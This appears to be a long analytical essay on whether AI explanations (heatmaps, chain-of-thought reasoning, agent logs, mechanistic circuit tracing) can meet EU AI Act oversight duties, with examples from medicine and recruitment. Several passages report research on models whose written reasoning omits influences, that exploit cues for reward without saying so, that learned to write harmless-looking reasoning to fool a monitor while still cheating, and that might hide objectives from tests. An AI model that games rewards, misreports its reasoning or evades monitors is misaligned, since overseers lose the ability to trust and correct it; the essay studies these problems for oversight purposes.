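If explanations so rarely help, hospitals could focus on measuring how well a system works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always done this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieves pain, because experience and trials showed that it did. Plausible theories about mechanisms, on the other hand, have often led to useless treatments. London concluded that an accurate, well-validated model doesn't have to be explainable.

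Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual decision. A heatmap over part of a lung doesn't show whether the model responded to fluid or to an irrelevant feature in the same place, and doctors tend to assume the model responded to whatever they would have looked for themselves. The three researchers recommended validating models thoroughly on diverse groups of patients instead.

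The usual reply is that a doctor can't tell from performance figures when to override a single output. Hatherley and colleagues, following Maya Krishnan, call this the reconciliation problem. Suppose a model recognises pneumonia correctly in 90 percent of cases and a doctor in 80 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 26 of every 100 patients, and the model will be right about 18 of those. A doctor who knows only the two averages should side with the model every time, even though this will be wrong for eight patients. Such a doctor would have very little use for the power to override in Article 14.

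More detailed figures solve part of the problem. A hospital might know that the model is right for only 60 percent of patients over 80, while the doctor is still right for 80 percent. The doctor and the model will then disagree on 44 of every 100 such patients, and the doctor will be right in 32 of those cases, so the doctor should follow their own judgment for this group. Separate testing on patients over 80 would also have exposed the age-biased model in the Jabbour study before any clinician used it.

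Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, want systems to give doctors this kind of information about how far to trust a recommendation. But in one study in Jackson and colleagues' review, displaying the system's certainty improved diagnosis overall, while performance fell when the displayed certainty was high.

An explanation could still sometimes identify a particular patient for whom the model has overlooked something, which figures for a group can't do. Hatherley et al. add that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgment either, yet their colleagues find them useful. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a human colleague can also answer questions and examine the patient again.

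London and Ghassemi and colleagues have the better case on priorities, because in the trials the quality of the prediction had a much larger effect than the explanation. The objection about single outputs describes a real need, but most explanations tested with doctors don't reliably meet it. These explanations may be more useful to people who check a model before anyone relies on it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors, so its predictions could go wrong if the pattern of visits changed. A developer with time to examine the whole model is better placed to discover this than a doctor looking at one patient.

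### The draft standard on human oversight

Article 14 doesn't require providers to show that staff catch errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that the Act only requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, and that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. Awareness may still help, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduce how much bias people adopt from an AI system. But the awareness requirement would be hard to enforce, because an authority can check whether a warning exists much more easily than whether anyone remains aware of it.

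The European draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, may make the duty more concrete. The table of contents that DIN has published covers most of Article 14:

- **Types of oversight:** review after the event, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, with a separate clause for cases in which a person can't intervene in real time.
- **Automation bias:** one clause on awareness (5.5.1) and one on testing (5.5.2).
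- **Interpreting outputs:** support for the people who oversee the system (5.6.1) and training material for them (5.6.2).
- **Intervention:** functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system into a safe state.

It also has clauses on measures the deployer must carry out, remote biometric identification, and what belongs in the instructions for use and the technical documentation.

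The clause on testing matters most here, because the Act mentions only awareness. The clause is short, and much will depend on what counts as a test. If a provider showed doctors only correct outputs, a persuasive explanation would look like a success. A useful test would include wrong outputs, as Jabbour and colleagues did, and compare how often doctors override them with and without the explanation. It would also count how often doctors override correct outputs, because a warning that made them reject everything would otherwise score perfectly.

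Such a test could also compare explanations with other safeguards. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors record their own judgment before they see the system's recommendation, or wait 30 seconds for it. The provider can build either measure into the software, but the hospital has to give its doctors enough time for it.

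## A language model's written reasoning offered as an explanation

A recruiter who screens applications with a language model can ask it why it rated a candidate poorly. The answer might be that the job requires three years of warehouse experience and the applicant has one. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the company that sells the screening tool must make its output interpretable, and the employer may have to explain a rejection. The model's own explanation seems to serve both purposes. It takes almost no effort to produce and describes the individual case in words an applicant can understand. Many current models already write out their reasoning before they answer.

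An intelligible answer may still be false, because the missing experience may not have affected the rating. The answer may also be unstable. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper on self-explanations, points out that the same model can produce different outputs and explanations for the same input.

### The cue test

Researchers usually don't know the true reason for a model's answer, so they supply one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model first answered A and now answers C, the cue very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. The measure is a fraction:

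F = (answers that switched to the cue and whose reasoning acknowledges it) / (all answers that switched to the cue)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions that each include a cue suggesting an answer. It switches to the suggested answer in 40 cases, and its reasoning acknowledges the cue in 10 of those. F is then 10/40, or 25 percent. The other 60 answers don't count because they show no influence from the cue that the reasoning could have reported.

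Some switches would have happened without the cue. To reduce these, *CRoS* (2026) uses only cues that suggest a wrong answer and only questions that the model answered correctly before. It also asks open-ended questions, since a model rarely gives the suggested answer by chance without options to choose from. Another language model then usually judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

### From 25 percent to 90 percent

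Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the best-known results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of cue to questions from two tests of academic knowledge. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the cue in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is honest.

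Young repeated the experiment with 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Of 35,856 answers to questions with a cue, 10,276 switched to the suggested answer, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 7,161 of these, or 69.7 percent. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also depended on the kind of cue:

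| Cue | What Young told the model | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

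The sixth cue, which moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

These figures don't show that training has solved the problem since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 74.8 percent in Young's. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the judge defined acknowledgment more broadly, and that the hosted model may have changed. The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. For the same texts, a second method that combined a keyword search with a panel of three models gave 82.6 percent overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, it gave 98.9 percent instead of 68.3. In a companion paper, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness isn't an objective property of a model that one number can express. A provider who advertised "90 percent faithful" explanations would therefore have to specify the cues and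 the judge.

Training seems to matter when the cues and the judge stay the same. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than the older DeepSeek-R1, while model size predicted almost nothing. But training for better answers doesn't reliably produce better explanations. Chen and colleagues found that it raised faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit cues for a reward, the models mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse outcome from an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating.

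Whether the recruiter receives the model's reasoning or only its answer also matters. Young searched for keywords in the reasoning that models write before answering and, separately, in their answers. The search found mentions of the cue in the reasoning in about 87.5 percent of cases and in the answer in about 28.6 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Keyword searches are crude, but that is unlikely to explain the overall gap of nearly 60 points. Applicants and recruiters will usually see the answer, and some providers show only a summary of the reasoning.

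### When the influence comes from a document

The usual test puts the cue in the user's message, but a screening tool may find influential information in a CV, an email or a database. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, tested what difference this makes. They gave 15 open-weight models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, information about a user's preferences, for example on politics. They varied whether the information appeared in the user's message or in a tool result, and whether it was a plain summary or raw emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer the preference.

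Gema and colleagues counted reasoning as faithful only if it recorded the decision to tailor the answer to the preference. In all 15 models, it did so less often when the preference came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer it. They also calculated how often a preference shaped an answer without any such record:

U = c × (1 − v)

Here *c* is the share of answers that follow the preference, and *v* is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. If half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 40 percent of them, U is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so 30 of every 100 answers follow the preference without recording the decision in their reasoning. Across the models, U was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for messages. An instruction to attribute all information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and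 widened it in four.

The reasoning hardly helped a reader detect tailored answers either. In the same study, the language model GPT-5.6-Luna, given both the answer and the reasoning, ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The reasoning added at most 2 percentage points, and it made no detectable difference for tool results.

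A tool that reads CVs works under these unfavourable conditions because it has to draw conclusions from raw documents. If it can also open a manager's mailbox and infers from old emails that the manager prefers younger staff, it might mark older applicants down without any sign of this in its written reasoning. Gema and colleagues didn't test hiring, and their cues concerned the user rather than a person the model was assessing, so the size of the effect in recruitment is unknown.

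### Why written reasoning may not be an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that chain of thought alone doesn't explain a model's answer. They expect a faithful explanation to meet four conditions:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step makes a difference. If one can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was decoration.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer follows from the stated steps and not from some other factor that the steps merely rationalise.
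- **Completeness.** The text discloses every critical cause, though not every internal operation.
- **Soundness.** The steps follow the standards of correct reasoning.

The fourth condition, soundness, fits badly with the others, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would have to be unsound. Barez and colleagues partly concede this and don't strictly require soundness. The first three conditions are enough for their argument.

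Barez and colleagues think that the way language models work makes it hard for written reasoning to explain an answer accurately. A model processes information in many components at once, while a text presents one step after another. Several internal routes can lead to the same answer, and the text describes at most one of them. For instance, a model may describe adding two numbers digit by digit when it partly relied on remembered sums. Barez and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lanham and colleagues in which a model explained that √144 is 12 because 144 = 12 × 12. After the researchers deleted that step, the model still answered 12. Much of the evidence about these internal routes comes from small models, but the cue tests on large models support the same conclusion.

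Barez and colleagues defend holding chain of thought to this standard even though people also invent reasons after the fact. They argue that one can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while users often accept chain of thought without any such check. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 research papers that used chain of thought. In 21.7 percent, the method or the safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40 percent.

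In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the cue test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Their three main models, all small, failed the test in at least 80 percent of cases. But when they replaced the failed reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed, so the reasoning had contributed to it. They also had the models answer the same question many times. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90 percent for Gemma but stayed below 50 percent for the other two models. When the cue was an answer key hidden in metadata, further attempts made almost no difference for any of the models.

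The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations is sound, but it doesn't help the recruiter much. A rejected applicant receives only one explanation, and if it omits the decisive factor, they can't contest that factor. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without added cues.

### What written reasoning can predict

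The most favourable evidence comes from researchers who tested whether explanations are useful. In Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model judged, for example, whether an employee was likely to leave a company, and explained its answer. A second model then had to predict what the first would answer about a similar employee who differed in at most two characteristics. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. If *a₀* and *a₁* are its accuracies in the two cases, the benefit of the explanation is

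G = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

G is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so an explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 85 percent has a G of 25 percent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, G for self-explanations ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that a model has some information about its own behaviour that an outside observer lacks.

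This test is closer to a recruiter's situation than a remark about a Stanford professor, because it uses realistic profiles and measures what the explanation reveals about similar people. Even with the best explanations, almost two-thirds of the prediction errors remained, and between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five models that made the predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A rejected applicant who received an explanation like this would be told that a neutral principle had decided the outcome when the deciding factor was sex. This wasn't the general pattern, because when models explained their predictions of people's incomes, the explanations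 were no more likely to mislead about the effect of sex, race or age than about that of other characteristics.

Written reasoning may be more reliable when a model can't do the task without it. In a long calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them again, so the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept this argument for some difficult tasks and recommend testing faithfulness task by task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes that necessity is enough of a safeguard. Rating an ordinary CV probably doesn't require written reasoning. A provider could check this by rating the same 100 CVs with the reasoning switched off. If 95 ratings stayed the same, the model evidently didn't need the text for most of the CVs.

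### What a recruiter could do with the text

A provider could offer self-explanations as the explanation function that Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe "where applicable". If the provider's own tests showed that these explanations often omit decisive influences, presenting them as the reasons for a rating would arguably breach the requirement that the instructions be correct. Describing them as unverified summaries and including the results of a cue test on CVs would be accurate and more useful to the employer.

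With that warning, the recruiter can use the text to find errors. If it refers to one year of warehouse experience and the CV lists four, the recruiter can spot the mistake within seconds. This helps with oversight whether or not the text is faithful to the model's reasoning, because the recruiter is checking a statement about the CV. The recruiter can't check in the same way whether the experience caused the low rating.

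What the employer should tell a rejected applicant depends on who made the decision. If the recruiter reads the CV, confirms that the experience is missing and rejects the applicant for that reason, then missing experience is the true reason for the recruiter's decision, whatever influenced the model. Article 86 would still require the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision.

If the tool ranks 500 applications and the recruiter opens only the first 20, the ranking is in effect the decision for the other 480 applicants, and after the SCHUFA judgment the GDPR's rule on automated decisions probably applies. The employer would then have to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", and a copy of the model's written reasoning wouldn't reliably do that. The employer could test that reasoning by changing an applicant's one year of experience to three and running both versions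 several times. If the change consistently moved the applicant into the first 20, the employer could truthfully write that three years of experience would have changed the result. The test wouldn't rule out that the applicant's age also counted.

### Logs of what an agent did

A recruiting agent might search a database, open a candidate's online profile, send a questionnaire and ask a manager for approval before it rejects anyone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* argues, without experimental evidence, for relying on a record of these steps instead of chain of thought. Its reasons are that the GDPR and the AI Act address systems and decisions, not transcripts of internal reasoning, and that people might not read an agent's explanation until after the agent has done something consequential. It recommends structured records that also cover access to memory and what the agent observed in its environment.

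The log is convincing evidence of errors in the process. If the agent opened the profile of another person with the same name, the log would show it, while the reasoning might describe that person's career as the applicant's. A complete log can also rule out influences. If it shows that the agent never received the applicant's photograph, the photograph can't have affected the result. The log also preserves tool results, the kind of influence that models in Gema and colleagues' study acknowledged least.

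A log of an agent's actions doesn't show how the model used what it received. If the agent rejects an applicant whose CV has a career break and a missing qualification, the log shows that it opened the CV and rejected the applicant, but not whether either of these affected the decision. For a tool that reads a CV and returns a rating in one step, a log adds almost nothing to what the recruiter already knows. An applicant would also struggle with hundreds of entries, so somebody would have to summarize them. Logs are a better record of an agent's actions than chain of thought, but they can't replace an explanation of its judgments.

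Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 sets out what this should mean in practice. It gives logging three general purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after the sale
- letting deployers monitor its operation

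An event can be a change in the system's inputs, accuracy, security status or data quality, or the absence of an expected change. The provider has to decide how much traceability is appropriate, depending on the system's purpose and the harm it could cause. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm.

The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that it operated in conformity with the version the provider placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A recruiting tool could pass this check while rejecting an applicant for a bad reason, and the definition doesn't mention the applicant. For remote biometric identification, prEN 18229-1 has separate clauses on recording input data and who reviews the results. Its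 table of contents lists no equivalent clauses for recruitment, although its general rules may lead a provider to log the same things.

CEN has scheduled publication for 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties apply to recruitment tools. Until then, an employer who wants a log that can help answer applicants should specify its contents in the contract with the provider. These should include the documents the agent opened, the model version, each tool result and the name of whoever approved the rejection. The log should also include the model's written reasoning, as a record of what the model wrote.

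## Tracing the steps inside a language model

Neither logs nor written reasoning reliably show how a recruiting tool turned a CV into a rating. A mechanistic explanation is an attempt to trace the steps inside the model. Researchers at Anthropic published two papers on this approach in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024.

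### From neurons to a graph of influences

A language model passes text through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from one token to another, and a block of artificial neurons then processes the information at each token. Looking at single neurons reveals little, because most respond to several unrelated things. Models apparently represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

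Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that correspond to one concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. Formally, a feature is a direction in the space of a network's activations (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, *Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). Two neurons span a plane, which has room for three directions 120 degrees apart, so two neurons can represent three concepts if those concepts are rarely active at the same time.

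To find features, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the neuron blocks. The training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where *y* is the output of a block, ŷ is the imitation, and the sum runs over all layers. The penalty keeps most features switched off at any moment, which makes the active ones easier to interpret. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

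Replacing the neuron blocks with this imitation gives a replacement model, which is easier to read than the original but only approximates it. For a smaller research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts that the original completed wrongly or with very high confidence.

To study one prompt, researchers correct the replacement model. They add whatever it missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. These corrections guarantee that the two models give the same output on that prompt, so the match doesn't show that they take the same steps.

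The researchers can then draw a graph of how the features influence each other. The influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where *a* is how active *s* is and *w* is the strength of the connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while a "capital" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.4. Their influences are 2 and 1.2, and the "Austin" feature becomes active if the total of 3.2 exceeds its threshold.

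A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes the least influential parts, and researchers then group features with related meanings by hand. A graph small enough to fit on a page leaves out much of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, the share of influence that comes from features and input tokens rather than from error nodes or deleted parts. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

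### Suppressing and swapping features

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model, Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested such hypotheses by changing features in Haiku itself.

Haiku supplied "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that it had first derived Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas and "capital", although a direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributed. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, while those for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals.

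Suppression alone is fairly weak evidence, because damaging almost any part of a network can change its output. A swap is a harder test, because the graph has to predict a specific new answer. The researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap should not have worked if the model had only memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin.

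### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answered 95. Asked how it had got there, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found a different procedure inside the model, with two paths running side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the result. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for "about 92".
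- The other path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorised addition table.

The two results together give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The graph contained no step that carried a 1. The same features were active when the model answered the question in a conversation and then described its method, so the mismatch doesn't come from comparing two different tasks.

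Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths separately. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the size estimate stayed mostly the same but the answer changed to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments are therefore better evidence that there are two paths than for any exact account of how the model computes the digits.

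Haiku described a correct way to add two numbers, but the description is not faithful to the method the model used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, while its own method of adding developed separately during training. The same could happen when a recruiting tool explains a rating, since its training data presumably contain many plausible reasons for rejecting applicants.

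In a second example, the researchers asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, a calculation it couldn't do, and added that the user had supposedly worked it out by hand and got 4. The graph showed that the model divided 4 by 5 and then presented 0.8 as the cosine. A cue test would have shown only that the suggested answer influenced the model's answer, but the graph also showed at which step this happened.

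### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

The largest gap is that the method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one part of a text rather than another. When Haiku was asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, the graph showed that it answered B because a feature for the correct option was active after "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. A tool that compares a CV with a job advert has to match passages in two documents, so its graphs could well have the same gap.

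The standard graph also omits inactive features, which can be decisive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact about a half-familiar person, researchers have to explain why those features were inactive. Feature labels can also be wrong. Even in simple addition, where researchers could check a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, they found that relying on ordinary text examples had led them to mislabel several features.

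Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the corrected replacement model predicts the effects of changes in the original. The two models responded in similar directions one layer after a change, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical). The differences grew considerably over further layers. Claims that one feature affects another nearby are therefore safer than claims about a long chain from the first word to the answer.

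### Does the network follow a proposed algorithm?

Researchers can also begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network. In causal abstraction, the theory behind this approach, a simple algorithm correctly summarizes a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes *s = a + b* and then *s + c*. A researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activity thought to represent *s* with the activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6. In the algorithm, *s* is now 9 and *c* is still 3, so the network should output 12 if it follows the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

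Methods for finding mechanisms used to be hard to compare because researchers tested them on different tasks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025, provides shared tasks. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as covering two problems, finding the circuit behind a behaviour and finding where a network represents a particular variable. Such a benchmark can help an auditor choose a method, but a good average score doesn't prove that the method correctly explains a particular recruiting tool.

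### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had learned the logical operation XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including these two:

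| Inputs A, B | A or B | A and B | Method 1: "or" but not "and" | A without B | B without A | Method 2: either of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods always give the same result, so testing the network's inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. Their intermediate values differ, so looking inside the network should show which one it uses.

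Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms, and both fitted the network with an interchange accuracy of 1, in a total of 159 places. They also looked first for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone, and found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. One reason there are so many interpretations is that researchers can often sort a neuron's activity into zeros and ones in more than one way. None of the networks they trained for a single task had exactly one circuit interpretation, and larger networks had more.

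These counts somewhat exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that would hardly matter to most people who need an explanation. A circuit that can do a task on its own is also not necessarily the one the full network uses. And the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn up to four tasks at once, so a language model, which has to do far more with its neurons, may have fewer. But nobody has shown this, and in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

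Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic answer: accepting any explanation that predicts behaviour and allows people to control it. This is enough for a developer who wants to repair a fault and can check whether the repair worked. It is less satisfactory where an explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", as the CJEU requires under the GDPR. An applicant loses nothing by hearing about the wrong mechanism if both mechanisms predict the same rating for every possible CV, but the difference could matter to the next applicant if they agree only on the CVs that the provider tested.

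### Would two analysts report the same thing?

An auditor would face a more practical version of the problem, which is whether two competent analysts who study the same model with the same software would report the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined this question using GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name.

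Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, such as how to disable a component and how to measure the effect, using only options from published software. A fixed program translated each resulting circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file under the AI Act, such as that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and involves many components. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 percent) located the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28.5 percent) in late ones.

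How to measure the effect is the most influential of the seven choices, but prescribing a single method would reduce the disagreement only to 59.4 percent. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing small circuits with large ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statements, 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed.

Mahale's circuits did not get the same sentences right more often than chance would predict, which is evidence against their being different descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale cites a 2026 study by Bayat Makou and colleagues that did find structurally different circuits carrying out the same computation.

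Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such evidence is stable enough to file. The provider lists all defensible settings and calculates π*, the share that leads to the most common statement. The evidence passes if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where α is the disagreement that the authority tolerates. With a tolerance of 20 percent, at least 80 percent of the settings would have to agree, about twice as many as in the experiment.

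The rule is useful because an authority could apply it without deciding which settings are correct. But it only tests for agreement, and results can agree without being informative. In Mahale's experiment, circuits with 5,000 or more connections always led to the same statement, and so did randomly chosen circuits of that size, probably because such large circuits include parts of nearly everything. A provider could therefore pass by reporting only huge circuits, so the rule would need a second condition, for example that random circuits fail the same test. The 73.2 percent also comes from one old model and one task, so it shouldn't be applied to current models.

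### Proposals for making the research auditable

Two other proposals concern the research behind a claim. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the two accounts impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for failed replications, criticism and partial results, which now tend to get lost in forum posts and private messages. Researchers would use this material to develop guidelines, and would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If a later study refuted an assumption, an auditor could see which claims depended on it.

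Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask for something that a single paper could do immediately. Anyone who claims to have found a cause inside a model should state the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. In the Texas example, a researcher would have to assume that:

- the swapped features account for all the paths to the answer, which the direct connection from Dallas to Austin puts in doubt
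- the swap didn't activate a path that is normally unused
- the word the model outputs is a good measure of the step under study

Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. They report the same for 30 more, but their coders read only the titles and abstracts, where few researchers would list assumptions. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, because listing assumptions takes a provider little effort and helps an auditor decide where to look first.

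### Evidence that a mechanism is absent

The evidence so far concerns mechanisms that researchers found, but a supervisor may be more interested in assurance that something isn't there, such as a hidden objective or a mechanism that marks down older applicants. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can't provide that assurance. If a model conceals an objective whenever someone tests it, its test results look the same as those of a model without the objective. Internal evidence could in principle distinguish the two, but Seth and Sankarapu consider the methods for obtaining it too immature to provide that assurance on their own.

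A search that finds no harmful mechanism is weak evidence that none exists if the method misses most of them. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model contains a harmful mechanism, and uses a method that would find it a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance is still 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.9), or just under 8 percent. Lindsey and colleagues consider their own method likely to miss important computations, and conclude that finding no problem should only slightly change an estimate of the danger.

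Some simpler methods detect more. A linear probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a property, such as deception, from a model's internal activity, but it doesn't explain how the model produces that property. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. They also say Google DeepMind has shifted from reconstructing whole circuits towards simpler tools like probes, partly because probes often worked better in practice than sparse autoencoder features, which resemble Anthropic's features.

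If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, however, such a probe would flag about 999 honest responses and at most 99 deceptive ones in every 100,000, so only about one flagged response in eleven would be deceptive. That may be acceptable for choosing which responses a person should check, but the probe doesn't establish that a model is free of deception, since it may miss forms that were not in its training examples.

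Developers already use internal evidence in their own assessments. Orgad and colleagues mention that Anthropic analysed internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude, and count this among the few cases where interpretability led to a concrete, tested action. Such an analysis can support a decision about a model without describing a complete circuit.

### Should regulation rely on mechanisms?

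*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) goes further and proposes basing audits, certification, insurance and procurement on mechanistic evidence. Developers would build models from separate, traceable parts and record which circuits produced a decision. A regulator could then confirm, for example, that a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination law.

The example is poorly chosen. In their 2026 paper, Seth and Sankarapu themselves classify limits on bias as a claim for which behavioural evidence is sufficient without mechanistic evidence. Comparing the ratings of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex costs less than tracing circuits and measures the effect the law regulates. Sengupta and colleagues also acknowledge that mechanistic work is expensive, that several explanations may fit one behaviour, and that a persuasive but wrong account could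 create false confidence in an audit. These are strong reasons not to require mechanistic evidence for certification now.

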